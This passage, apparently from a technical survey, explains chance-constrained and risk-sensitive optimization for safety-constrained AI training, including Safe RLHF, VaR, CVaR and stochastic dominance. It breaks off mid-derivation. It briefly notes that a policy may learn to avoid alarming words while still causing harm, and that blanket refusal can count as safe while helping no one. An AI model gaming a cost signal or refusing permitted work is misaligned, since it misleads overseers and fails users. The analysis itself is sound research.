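# Chance-constrained and distributionally robust optimization for training AI systems under safety constraints

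## Probabilistic safety constraints and the problem they are meant to solve

Chance-constrained optimization looks for the best decision when some requirement must hold with a stated probability instead of always. A reservoir operator, for example, may want the cheapest schedule of releases that floods the valley in at most one year out of a hundred. Distributionally robust optimization, a later field, does not assume that such probabilities are known exactly, and looks for decisions that remain acceptable across a range of plausible ones. Both fields grew up in operations research, which applies mathematics to planning and logistics. Researchers who train AI systems now borrow from both because they face a similar problem. They want a system to be as useful as possible while limiting harm that depends partly on chance.

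Whether an AI system causes harm depends partly on chance. Users send prompts that nobody foresaw. A language model also picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a harmless response one time and a harmful one the next. A rule that harm must never occur may therefore be impossible to satisfy, except perhaps by a system that does nothing.

Stating the problem exactly takes a few terms. A policy is the trained system seen as a rule that turns a situation or prompt into an action or response, possibly a random one. A cost is a number that scores how harmful an episode or response is, and higher is worse. The threshold $\tau$ is the cost above which an outcome counts as a failure. The tolerance $\alpha$ is the share of outcomes that may fail, for instance 0.05. Write $\pi_\theta$ for a policy with adjustable parameters $\theta$ (the weights of a neural network), $x$ for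 a situation that comes from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$, $y$ for what the policy does in it, $r(x,y)$ for the reward, which scores usefulness, and $c(x,y)$ for the cost. The general problem is then

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \quad \text{subject to} \quad P\big(c(x,y) > \tau\big) \le \alpha, \qquad x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x).$$

The condition on the right is a chance constraint. Someone has to choose and justify what $c$ measures, where to set the threshold $\tau$, how large $\alpha$ may be, and which distribution $\mathcal{D}$ represents the world. Many papers state the same requirement as a minimum probability of no violation, such as 0.95, and some use $\alpha$ for that number rather than for the small probability of violation.

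### Heating oil and the first chance constraints

The idea came from a job scheduling heating oil production for Standard Oil of New Jersey, which Charnes, Cooper and Symonds (1958) worked on in *Cost Horizons and Certainty Equivalents*. Demand for heating oil depends on the weather. Charnes, Cooper and colleagues (1972) recalled in *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming* that the first model was a game against nature, which assumed the weather would always turn out as badly as possible. They gave this up because such "clairvoyant malevolence" did not seem to them to fit the way weather behaves.

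A second difficulty was the company's own rule that it must supply all demand. In some winters, demand could exceed what the company's resources would cover, and an investigation found that this had already happened several times. The modellers therefore wanted a way to express a rule that holds "almost all, but not all, the time". Distributionally robust optimization later reintroduced the adversary but limited what it could do.

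Charnes and Cooper named the method and gave it its general form in 1959, in *Chance-Constrained Programming*. Their problem is to find a decision rule, a function from what the planner has observed to what the planner does next. The planner fixes the rule's form in advance, for example as a constant or a linear function. A neural network policy is also a decision rule in this sense, drawn from a far larger class of functions.

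### One hazard or several

A system can usually fail in more than one way. Individual chance constraints limit the probability of each failure separately, while a joint chance constraint limits the probability that any of them happens. Suppose a team lists ten hazards, and each occurs in 1% of episodes, the most its individual constraint allows. The policy fails in 10% of episodes if no two hazards occur in the same episode, in about 9.6% if they are independent ($1 - 0.99^{10}$), and in 1% if they always occur together. All three cases satisfy the individual constraints, so reading "each risk is at most 1%" as "the total risk is at most 1%" can understate the risk by a factor of ten.

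A simple repair is to hold each hazard to 0.1%, which keeps the joint rate at or below 1% however the hazards overlap. If they do overlap, though, this limit is stricter than necessary. When the hazards always occur together, the policy fails in at most 0.1% of episodes, although the team would have accepted 1%, and it may have given up considerable usefulness to get there. This gap, together with the performance lost to it, is called conservatism.

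The alternative is to constrain the joint probability itself, as Miller and Wagner did in *Chance Constrained Programming with Joint Constraints* (1965). Most solvers needed concave constraints, which leave a set of permitted decisions without dents or holes, so that a search that can no longer improve its answer has found the best one. But the joint probability is not concave for many distributions of practical importance. Miller and Wagner showed that taking its logarithm makes the constraint concave for an important class of problems in which the random quantities stand alone on one side of each inequality, as when a planned supply has to cover a random demand. When the coefficients that multiply the decisions are random and normally distributed, the constraint is again not concave.

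Prékopa, in *Logarithmic concave measures with application to stochastic programming*, published in 1971, found a condition that covers far more cases, including random quantities that depend on one another. A distribution is log-concave if, for any convex sets $A$ and $B$ and any $t$ between 0 and 1,

$$P\big(tA + (1-t)B\big) \ge P(A)^t \, P(B)^{1-t}.$$

Suppose the constraints are $g_i(z) \ge \beta_i$, where $z$ is the decision, each $g_i$ is a concave function, and the random $\beta_i$ have a log-concave joint distribution, such as a normal distribution. Prékopa showed that the logarithm of the probability that all the constraints hold is then concave in $z$. The decisions that meet the joint chance constraint therefore form a convex set, which standard methods can search.

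Very little of this applies to neural networks. A policy's failure rate depends on its weights through many layers of nonlinear functions, and Prékopa's conditions do not hold. Training can stop at a policy that violates the constraint but that no small change to its weights would improve. This is one reason people who train AI systems rarely work with the chance constraint as written.

### The limit on average cost

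What they mostly use is a limit on the average. The standard model of sequential decisions is the Markov decision process, in which a policy sees a state, picks an action, collects a reward and moves on, partly at random, to the next state. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost $c_t$ at each step $t$ and a budget $b$ for the expected total:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le b,$$

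where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number below one, makes later costs count for less. The budget $b$ and the threshold $\tau$ do different jobs. The budget caps an average over many episodes, while the threshold marks the single episode that counts as a failure. The two kinds of limit coincide only in a special case, when the cost is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, because the average cost is then the failure rate.

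To train a policy under a budget, researchers penalize it for going over. Training maximizes the reward minus $\lambda$ times the amount by which the policy exceeds the budget, where $\lambda$ is a Lagrange multiplier that sets the weight of the penalty. Training also adjusts $\lambda$, raising it while the policy is over budget and lowering it when the policy is under.

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied this machinery to language models. It builds on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model trains to score well on the reward model. Ordinary RLHF uses one overall preference for each pair, but Dai and colleagues had crowdworkers judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. In their example, the prompt asks how to become a serial killer, and a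 response that explains in full is preferred for helpfulness, while one that refuses and mentions the legal risks is preferred for harmlessness. The crowdworkers also marked each response safe or unsafe. "Safe" meant no risk in any of 14 categories, from hate speech to financial crime, so the label is a joint condition in the sense above.

The helpfulness judgments trained a reward model $R$. The harmlessness judgments and the safety labels trained a cost model $C$, a learned network that predicts the cost of a response, here with scores above zero for harmful responses and below zero for harmless ones. As first stated, the goal was stricter than any chance constraint: $C(x,y) \le 0$ for every prompt and every response. Dai and colleagues judged this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, and put an average in its place:

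$$\max_\theta \; J_R(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] + d \le 0.$$

The constant $d$, which is set by hand, tightens or loosens the limit. It is meant to control the probability of harmful responses, but it does so only loosely. With $d = 3$, the average cost must be $-3$ or lower. A policy meets this limit if every response costs $-3$, in which case none are harmful, but also if 90% of responses cost $-5$ and 10% cost $+15$, in which case 10% are harmful.

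The Lagrangian form of the problem is $\min_\theta \max_{\lambda \ge 0} \, [-J_R(\theta) + \lambda J_C(\theta)]$, and training alternates between its two players. Without the terms that keep the model close to its starting point, step $k$ is

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + \frac{\eta}{1+\lambda_k}\,\nabla_\theta \big[J_R(\theta_k) - \lambda_k J_C(\theta_k)\big], \qquad \ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \kappa\,\lambda_k\,J_C(\theta_k),$$

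where $\eta$ and $\kappa$ are step sizes. The first update moves the policy toward more reward and less cost. The second resets the price, and the logarithm keeps the price positive. In the third round of training Dai and colleagues used $d = 3$, $\kappa = 0.04$ and a starting value of $\lambda = 1$. If the average cost at that point is $-1$, then $J_C = 2$, the logarithm of $\lambda$ rises by 0.08, and $\lambda$ becomes 1.083. If the average cost is $-5$, $\lambda$ falls to 0.923. A single step changes little, but the changes add up for as long as the policy stays on one side of the limit. For the policy update Dai and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that keeps each step small, and *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) refers to the combination as PPO-Lagrangian.

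Dai and colleagues ran three rounds of training on Alpaca-7B, a small open model of the time. By the crowdworkers' labels, harmful responses on their evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges also rated the final model more helpful than the original. A multiplier that adjusted during training did better than all seven fixed weights they tried, which ranged from 0.01 to 100. The fall in harmful responses is harder to attribute to the constraint alone, since each round also added new preference data and, from the second round on, new prompts from researchers who attacked the model. The training problem also did not require a rate of 2.45%, which they measured afterwards.

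Recent work still uses the average-cost form. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) starts from the same constrained problem, but applies the trade-off while the model generates text instead of changing its weights. (It writes $\tau$ for the budget on the average, a common source of confusion.) In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) replace the moving multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only when the average cost exceeds its limit. They object that multiplier methods guarantee the limit only on average over the training iterations, but their own method also enforces safety in expectation. They argue that enforcing it for every response would require optimizing against the single worst response, which makes training brittle. Charnes and his colleagues had much the same objection to planning for the worst possible weather.

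### Where the uncertainty comes from

A failure rate of 2.45% is a statement about chance, and chance comes into it at several points that call for different remedies.

Outcomes vary even when the distribution is known. In the heating-oil model, the planners took the joint distribution of the random quantities as given but still could not predict the next winter. The tolerance $\alpha$ applies to this kind of randomness, which a different policy may reduce but more data will not.

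Having few samples also causes error. Suppose a policy truly fails 5% of the time and a team checks 200 responses. The team should expect about ten failures but could easily see four or sixteen, which would give a measured rate of 2% or 8%. Small tolerances make this much worse, because 200 responses will usually contain no failures whether the true rate is 0.1% or 0.01%. *Chance constrained optimization*, a set of MIT lecture slides, calls a confidence level of 0.999 (a tolerance of 0.001) "meaningless" unless one is sure about the tails of the distribution. More data does reduce this error, and statistical tests can quantify what remains.

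More data from the old distribution does not help when the distribution changes after deployment. People use a released model in ways its developers never sampled, and some try to break it. Dai and colleagues encountered a mild version of this problem during training. Their model soon handled most of the safety prompts in the original collection, and they needed deliberate attacks to find prompts on which it still failed. Their final rate therefore applies to one particular mixture of prompts. Ambiguity sets, the collections of distributions used in distributionally robust optimization, are meant to account for such changes in advance.

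The word "probability" hides one more ambiguity. In a chance constraint it ranges over outcomes: of all the responses this policy gives, what share fails? In a statistical guarantee it ranges over datasets. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, ask of their training algorithm that

$$\Pr\big(g(\mathrm{alg}(S)) \le 0\big) \ge 1 - \delta,$$

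where $S$ is the random dataset, $\mathrm{alg}(S)$ is the policy that the algorithm returns, and $g$ is the policy's expected cost minus the limit. With $\delta = 0.05$, a team that repeated the whole exercise on fresh data would get a policy over the limit at most one time in twenty, in the long run. That is a useful thing to know, but it does not mean that 95% of responses are safe. The quantity inside the brackets is still an average cost, and the average can hide any number of failures that cheaper responses offset. A team that cares about the failure rate needs both probabilities, one inside the other:

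$$\Pr\nolimits_{S}\Big( P\big(c(x,y) > \tau\big) \le \alpha \Big) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

Chittepu and colleagues also let their algorithm return "No Solution Found" when the data cannot support the guarantee, and they assume this answer is safe. That seems reasonable as long as somebody then decides what to deploy instead, though the fallback they mention, the base model, has no guarantee of its own. But an algorithm that always gave this answer would satisfy the requirement. The same problem arises with single responses because, as Dai and colleagues point out, a model that refuses to answer can count as safe without helping anyone.

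A constraint can also penalize safe responses. Pandit and colleagues gave the Safe RLHF cost model a reply that refused to help someone obtain sensitive government data and called social engineering "dangerous and unethical". The cost model scored the refusal 0.70, which counts as unsafe, and Pandit and colleagues attribute the score to the reply's alarming words. A policy trained against such scores may learn to avoid those words while still causing some of the harm. A low failure rate after training therefore does not, on its own, show what the policy's users care about most, which is whether the constraint blocks the harm it is meant to prevent or only makes the system overcautious.

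## Choosing what to bound: average harm, frequency of failure or severity of the worst cases

A limit on average cost, such as the one in Safe RLHF, can admit a policy whose worst episodes have costs far above the limit. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives an example with a limit of 25. A policy incurs no cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its average cost is 10, so it meets the limit. The average over the ten worst episodes is 100, so a limit of 25 on that average would reject the policy.

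Neither verdict is right for every kind of harm. If the cost measures wasted electricity, the bill depends only on the average. If a cost of 100 represents a crushed hand, the 90 harmless episodes do not make up for it. Before training, a team therefore has to decide which feature of the cost distribution to limit.

### How often, and how badly

Let $Z$ be the cost of one episode or response. Value-at-risk (VaR) is the cost that only the worst $\alpha$ share of outcomes exceed:

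$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(Z) = \min\{z : P(Z > z) \le \alpha\}.$$

The chance constraint $P(Z > \tau) \le \alpha$ is equivalent to $\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(Z) \le \tau$. With a threshold of $\tau = 25$, the example policy just satisfies the constraint at a tolerance of $\alpha = 0.1$, because $Z$ exceeds 25 in exactly 10% of its episodes, but violates it at $\alpha = 0.05$.

If the ten bad costs rise from 100 to 10,000, the share of episodes above 25 is still 10%, so the policy still passes at a tolerance of 0.1. Its average cost, however, rises to 1,000, forty times the budget. A chance constraint can therefore accept a policy that a limit on the average rejects, so it is not simply a stricter version of that limit. The 5% VaR is the least one can lose in the worst 5% of cases, as Acerbi, Nordio and Sirtori (2001) point out in *Expected Shortfall as a Tool for Financial Risk Management*. People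 often mistakenly describe it as the most one can lose in those cases.

Because VaR ignores how large the losses beyond its threshold are, minimizing it can lead to dangerous choices. *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017) compares two options for a robot. The first gives a loss of 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The second gives a loss of 1, 1.99 or ten billion, with the same probabilities. At a tolerance of 0.3, the VaR is 2 for the first option and 1.99 for the second, so a robot that minimizes VaR accepts a one-in-five chance of a ten billion loss to lower its VaR by 0.01.

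Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), also known in finance as expected shortfall, averages over the whole tail:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha \mathrm{VaR}_u(Z)\,du.$$

For the example policy at $\alpha = 0.1$ it is 100, and it rises to 10,000 when the bad costs do. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, found a formula that does not require anyone to work out the VaR first:

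$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \min_t \Big\{\, t + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(Z-t)_+\big] \Big\},$$

where $(Z-t)_+$ is the amount by which the cost exceeds $t$, or zero if it does not. The number $t$ is a trial cutoff for the tail. In the example, with $\alpha = 0.1$ and $t$ between 0 and 100, the average excess is $0.1 \times (100 - t)$. Dividing by $\alpha$ gives $100 - t$, and adding $t$ gives 100. Any cutoff below 0 or above 100 gives more, so the minimum is 100. The smallest cutoff that reaches the minimum is 0, which is the VaR. Because the formula contains only an ordinary average, an optimizer can estimate it from samples and adjust the policy and $t$ together, which helps make CVaR a popular stand-in for a chance constraint.

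Rockafellar and Uryasev assumed continuous costs, for which CVaR equals the average of all costs at or above the VaR. Many papers use this average as the definition. But in the example, the VaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ is 0 and every episode costs at least 0, so the average includes every episode and gives 10 instead of 100. This matters because safety costs are often counts of violations, with many episodes tied at zero. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, showed that the integral above avoids the problem for any distribution with a finite average in the tail. They also proved that the average of the worst $\alpha$ share of a sample converges to the CVaR as the sample grows. The usual sample estimate of VaR may not converge; in the example, it keeps jumping between 0 and 100, depending on whether slightly fewer or more than 10% of the sampled episodes went wrong.

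### Weighting the tail more gradually

CVaR gives equal weight to everything in the worst $\alpha$ share and none to the rest. Entropic risk has no such cutoff:

$$\rho_\beta(Z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta Z}\big], \qquad \beta > 0.$$

The entropic risk is close to the mean cost when $\beta$ is small and approaches the worst possible cost as $\beta$ grows. The example policy has an entropic risk of 15.9 at $\beta = 0.01$, within the budget, and 77 at $\beta = 0.1$. The right $\beta$ depends on the units of cost. If a team multiplies its costs by ten, so that a bad episode counts as 1,000 instead of 100, the entropic risk at $\beta = 0.01$ rises by a factor of 49, from 15.9 to about 770.

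Spectral risk measures let the team draw the weighting curve itself. Write $Q_Z(q)$ for the cost at quantile $q$, so that $Q_Z(0.9)$ is the cost that 90% of outcomes stay at or below. Then

$$\rho_\phi(Z) = \int_0^1 Q_Z(q)\,\phi(q)\,dq,$$

where the weight $\phi$ is never negative, never decreases as $q$ rises, and integrates to 1. A flat $\phi = 1$ gives the mean, and $\phi = 1/\alpha$ on the worst $\alpha$ share gives CVaR. In between, the rising line $\phi(q) = 2q$ gives the example policy a risk of 19, which passes, while the steeper $\phi(q) = 3q^2$ gives 27.1, which fails. Few teams could say which of those two curves describes their attitude to harm.

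Mixtures are easier to defend. Majumdar and Pavone explain that every spectral risk measure is a weighted average of CVaRs at different tolerances, and that the mean is the CVaR at $\alpha = 1$. A team that cares equally about routine harm and the worst tenth of episodes could bound the average of the mean harm over all episodes and the mean harm over the worst tenth, which is 55 in the example.

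| Quantity | Ten bad episodes cost 100 each | Ten bad episodes cost 10,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10 | 1,000 |
| Share of episodes above 25 | 10% | 10% |
| CVaR, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 100 | 10,000 |
| Entropic risk, $\beta = 0.01$ | 15.9 | 9,770 |
| Spectral risk, $\phi(q) = 2q$ | 19 | 1,900 |

### Comparison with a reference policy

A team that already has an acceptable policy can ask that a new one be no worse at any level of severity. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, bring this idea to language models through first-order stochastic dominance. The new policy's cost is stochastically smaller than the reference's if

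$$P(Z_{\text{new}} > z) \le P(Z_{\text{ref}} > z) \quad \text{for every } z,$$

or equivalently if $Q_{\text{new}}(q) \le Q_{\text{ref}}(q)$ at every quantile. A policy that meets this condition is at least as good as the reference on its mean, its failure rate at every threshold, and its CVaR at every tolerance. It may still be unsafe, because a policy can improve on a terrible reference and remain terrible.

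Many pairs of policies are not comparable in this way. Take the 90/10 policy as the reference, and suppose a new policy costs 0 in 95 episodes and 200 in the other five. It fails half as often but twice as badly, so neither dominates. Chittepu and colleagues therefore relax the condition and require that

$$\int_0^1 \big(Q_{\text{ref}}(q) - Q_{\text{new}}(q)\big)_+\,dq \ge \kappa.$$

The integral adds up the improvements and ignores reversals, the quantiles at which the new policy is worse. Here the cost improves by 100 over 5% of outcomes, so the integral is 5. The new policy satisfies the constraint with $\kappa = 5$, although its average cost is unchanged and its worst 5% of outcomes cost twice as much as before. Chittepu and colleagues prove that the mean falls by the full $\kappa$ if there are no reversals, and prove the same for other spectral risks when the integral uses the matching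 weights. They report that reversals typically shrink toward zero near the end of training. Anyone who relies on this constraint should also measure the reversals.

### What a limit on the average guarantees

For costs that are never negative, a limit on the average does restrict how often the policy fails. Markov's inequality states that a cost with mean $\mu$ satisfies

$$P(Z > \tau) \le \frac{\mu}{\tau}.$$

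If a larger share of episodes cost more than $\tau$, those episodes alone would push the average above $\mu$.

*Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) proves that for any failure rate $\alpha$ with $\alpha\tau < \mu$, some nonnegative cost has a mean of at most $\mu$ and still exceeds $\tau$ with probability $\alpha$. The proof uses a cost that is slightly more than $\tau$ with probability $\alpha$ and zero otherwise. Markov's inequality rules out failure rates above $\mu/\tau$, but every rate below $\mu/\tau$ remains possible.

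The limit on the average is therefore a useful control on how often episodes fail only when the budget is much smaller than the threshold. With a budget of 25 and a threshold of 50, nearly half of all episodes could fail, so the limit barely restricts how often they do. If the threshold is 10,000 instead, at most 0.25% could fail, and a team might need no other constraint.

A team can also choose a limit on average cost that guarantees one of the other constraints. An average of at most $\alpha\tau$ guarantees the chance constraint, so for a threshold of 25 and a tolerance of 0.05 the limit is 1.25. CVaR is at most $\mu/\alpha$, so an average of 2.5 keeps the mean cost of the worst tenth of episodes at or below 25. These limits are conservative, since a policy with a cost of exactly 3 in every episode would break the limit of 2.5 although none of its episodes comes near 25.

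None of these guarantees holds if costs can be negative without limit. Entesari and Fazlyab start from such a case, where the cost is the change in a model's loss on safety examples during fine-tuning. This change is negative wherever the model has improved, so easy improvements can offset severe failures. Safe RLHF's cost scores have the same weakness because they are negative for harmless responses. If the scores have a lower bound, the team can shift them to start at zero and apply Markov's inequality, but the result may be weak. For example, with a lower bound of $-5$, an average of $-3$ guarantees only that at most 40% of responses score above zero. It is simpler to count every negative score as zero before averaging.

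### Coherence, and risks that add up

Much of the case for CVaR over VaR rests on a set of four properties that Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999) proposed in *Coherent Measures of Risk*. A measure that has all four is coherent. To explain them for robots, Majumdar and Pavone imagine an agency that demands a deposit $\rho(Z)$ to cover whatever costs a robot may cause:

- Monotonicity: a robot that costs at least as much as another in every outcome needs at least as large a deposit.
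- Translation invariance: a certain extra cost of $c$ raises the deposit by $c$.
- Positive homogeneity: multiplying all costs by a positive number multiplies the deposit by the same number.
- Subadditivity: two robots together need no more than the sum of their separate deposits, or $\rho(Z + Z') \le \rho(Z) + \rho(Z')$.

These rules are easy to break by accident. Robotics researchers have often used the mean plus the variance, which violates monotonicity. Majumdar and Pavone give the example of a controller whose loss is 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability, for which this measure gives 3.75. A second controller has losses of 2, 2, 3 and 4 in the same four situations. Its loss is never lower than the first controller's, yet the measure gives about 3.44 and so rates it as less risky. Entropic risk breaks positive homogeneity, as the change of units showed. CVaR and the other spectral measures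 have all four properties.

VaR lacks only subadditivity. Acerbi and colleagues show this with two bonds that never default together. Each bond repays 100 with probability 95%, 90 with probability 2% and 70 with probability 3%. Its expected repayment is 98.9, and a loss is any shortfall from that amount. At a tolerance just below 5%, each bond's VaR is 8.9, because the probability of losing 8.9 or more is 5%, slightly above the tolerance, while the probability of losing more than 8.9 is only 3%. An investor who holds both bonds has a 6% chance that one of them repays only 70, for a combined loss of 27.8. The pair's VaR is therefore 27.8, well above the 17.8 obtained by adding the two separate VaRs. The CVaR is about 20.9 for each bond and 27.8 for the pair, which is less than the sum of the separate CVaRs.

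Similarly, two modules of an AI system can each satisfy their own chance constraint while the whole system violates its constraint. With CVaR, a team can divide a risk budget among the modules, and the total stays within the budget if each module stays within its share. Because CVaR is coherent, it also equals the average loss under the worst distribution in a set, which links it to distributionally robust optimization.

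However, subadditivity is not always desirable. *An unexpected stochastic dominance* (Chen, 2022) shows that when independent losses have tails so heavy that their mean is infinite, spreading exposure over several of them makes the total loss more likely to exceed any given threshold. A measure that rewards diversification would therefore be misleading. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) notes that CVaR can also be infinite in this setting, while VaR stays finite. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) stresses that the dominance result does not hold for losses with a finite mean. Bounded scores from a cost model always have a finite mean, but the real harm they represent might not.

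In other systems the property has no clear meaning. Majumdar and Pavone mention a humanoid robot whose cost combines the tilt of its torso with the error in its gaze. The robot cannot do one task without the other, so a separate deposit for each makes little sense. A chatbot response with a single harm score also has no parts to add up. In such cases, the only argument for CVaR is that it accounts for severity.

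### When a frequency limit is the better choice

Bounding severity is useful only if some failures are worse than others. Majumdar and Pavone consider chance constraints suitable for yes-or-no events such as collisions. If every failure has a loss of 1 and everything else has a loss of 0, the CVaR over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases is the failure rate divided by $\alpha$, capped at 1. Limiting the CVaR of the worst 10% of cases to 0.5 is then a more complicated way to require a failure rate of at most 5%.

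Even when some failures are worse than others, it may be impossible to score how much worse. A quantile criterion such as VaR only requires outcomes to be ranked from better to worse, and *Quantile Reinforcement Learning* (2016) lists this among its main advantages. CVaR averages the worst outcomes, so it needs severity scores whose averages are meaningful. Suppose two policies each run for 100 episodes. Policy A's ten worst episodes each score 100, while policy B's ten worst include nine that score 50 and one that scores 400. The average is 100 for A and 85 for B, so CVaR favours B. Squaring all the scores leaves their order unchanged, but the averages become 10,000 for A and 18,250 for B, so CVaR now favours A. A chance constraint that counts scores above 75 as failures gives failure rates of 10% for A and 1% for B, and these rates stay the same when the scores and the threshold are both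 squared.

Majumdar and Pavone avoid this problem by assuming that costs are in money. Cost models for language models rarely have such a scale. Chittepu and colleagues fit theirs to pairwise comparisons using the Bradley–Terry model, in which the gap between two scores reflects how likely a judge is to call one response more harmful. A gap of 2 means that judges pick the higher-scoring response about 88% of the time. Judges might agree almost unanimously that a mild insult is worse than a greeting but split evenly over which of two weapon recipes is worse, so the first pair would be further apart on the scale than the second. Averages of such scores partly measure agreement instead of harm, which weakens a limit on the mean as much as a limit on CVaR. A chance constraint still needs a sensible threshold, but people can check it by reading responses that score close to it.

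Under a frequency limit, training can still move harm into the share of outcomes the limit allows. When severity is hard to score precisely, using several chance constraints at once can reduce this risk. For example, a team might allow 5% of responses to be at least mildly harmful but only 0.01% to be severely harmful. Judges would then need to sort responses into severity classes, but not to quantify how much worse one class is than another.

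### Matching the limit to the harm

| Kind of harm | Quantity to limit | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Small harms that add up, such as wasted energy | Mean | Numerical costs from a representative sample |
| Failures that are about equally bad, or that people can only rank | Failure rate (VaR) | Pass-or-fail labels, and enough trials for failures to appear |
| Failures that range from mild to disastrous on a meaningful scale | CVaR | Numerical costs, with many outcomes in the worst $\alpha$ share |
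| Routine harm and disasters that both matter | Spectral risk | Numerical costs across the whole range, and a reason for the weights |
| Harm whose importance rises steeply with its size | Entropic risk | Costs in fixed units, and good coverage of the very largest |
| Any increase in harm over a policy already in use | Stochastic dominance | Costs of both policies on the same distribution of prompts |

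Data for the tail is the hardest to get. An estimate of the worst-decile CVaR from 100 episodes uses only ten of them, and at $\alpha = 0.01$ it uses only one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) presents a method for finding rare harmful responses with fewer samples. The method alters a model's internal activations to create an unsafe version, samples responses from that version, and reweights them by how likely the original model was to produce them. It estimates the probability of harm for a given prompt, which can be used directly for a frequency limit. A severity limit would also need a score for each harmful response.

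The CVaR also depends on whether the tail is taken over all responses or separately for each prompt. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests scoring several responses to each prompt and averaging the worst of them. Suppose one model always fails on one prompt in ten, and another fails one time in ten on every prompt. Each failure has a harm score of 100, and all other responses score 0. Over all responses, both models have a worst-decile CVaR of 100. If the CVaR is instead computed for each prompt and then averaged, it is 10 for the first model and 100 for the second, so averaging over prompts can hide a prompt that always produces harm.

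No general rule fixes the tolerance $\alpha$. According to *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, people usually take it from regulation or try several values to see how much the answer changes. For the 90/10 policy, the CVaR is $10/\alpha$ when $\alpha$ is at least 0.1, so the policy stays within the budget of 25 only if $\alpha$ is at least 0.4, which means averaging harm over at least the worst 40% of episodes.

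## Replacing the chance constraint with one that can be trained on

A training algorithm cannot directly use a chance constraint, such as a requirement that at most 5% of responses have a cost above the threshold. Training changes a network's weights in small steps, and each step needs a gradient, the direction in which a small change improves the score fastest. The constraint counts failures with an indicator that is 1 if the cost $Z$ exceeds the threshold $\tau$ and 0 otherwise. If a response has a cost of 30 and the threshold is 25, a small change in the weights may lower the cost to 29.9, but the indicator stays at 1. The indicator's gradient is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is undefined.

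When a policy samples its actions, reinforcement learning can get around this by making the actions from failed episodes less likely. But the signal comes only from failures, which are rare by design. With a failure rate of 1%, about 37% of batches of 100 episodes contain no failure. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) calls this signal extremely sparse and shows that estimates based on it become unstable as the permitted failure rate shrinks.

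The set of permitted policies can also have gaps. Suppose a team checks a policy on 20 prompts and allows it to fail at most one. The policy has a single adjustable number $x$ between $-1$ and 1. It always passes the first 18 prompts, fails the 19th if $x$ is above $-0.5$, and fails the 20th if $x$ is below 0.5. The constraint therefore permits values at either end, where the policy fails only one prompt, but excludes those between $-0.5$ and 0.5, where it fails both. An optimizer that starts at one end cannot reach a better policy at the other by small permitted steps. With 1,000 prompts and 50 permitted failures, there are about $10^{85}$ ways to choose which 50 prompts the policy may fail.

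Even when the permitted set has no gaps, the probability can be hard to compute. *On safe tractable approximations of chance constraints* (Nemirovski, 2012) gives the example of a weighted sum of independent quantities, each uniform between 0 and 1. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no fast algorithm can compute with high accuracy the probability that such a sum exceeds a limit. For linear constraints, normally distributed data are essentially the only general case that avoids both problems.

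### Functions that lie above the step

The usual remedy is to replace the step with a function that is easier to work with and never falls below it. Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006), in *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs*, worked out a family of such replacements. Let $\psi$ be a function that is never negative and is at least 1 for every positive number. Then, for any $\beta > 0$,

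$$P(Z > \tau) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[\psi(\beta(Z-\tau))\big].$$

The bound holds because $\psi$ is at least 1 for every failure and at least 0 for every other outcome. A policy that keeps the right-hand side at or below $\alpha$ therefore meets the chance constraint, which makes the new condition a safe surrogate for the original. The scale $\beta$ sets how steeply $\psi$ rises near the threshold. Every positive $\beta$ gives a valid bound, so the optimizer can search for the value that gives the smallest bound.

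Nemirovski and Shapiro also require $\psi$ to be convex and nondecreasing, with $\psi(0) = 1$. The surrogate is then convex whenever $Z$ is a convex function of the decision for each outcome. Three common choices are the hinge $(1+\beta z)_+$, the squared hinge $\big((1+\beta z)_+\big)^2$ and the exponential $e^{\beta z}$, where $z = Z - \tau$ is the excess over the threshold.

For any convex choice, some hinge gives a bound at least as tight. A convex function that equals 1 at zero lies on or above its tangent line there, $1 + az$, where $a$ is the slope. Since the function is also never negative, it lies on or above $(1+az)_+$, which is the hinge with $\beta = a$.

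The hinge is also CVaR, the average cost of the worst $\alpha$ share of outcomes, in another form. Write $s = 1/\beta$ and $t = \tau - s$. Then

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}\big[(1+\beta(Z-\tau))_+\big] \le \alpha
&\iff \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(Z-\tau+s)_+\big] \le s \\
&\iff t + \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(Z-t)_+\big] \le \tau .
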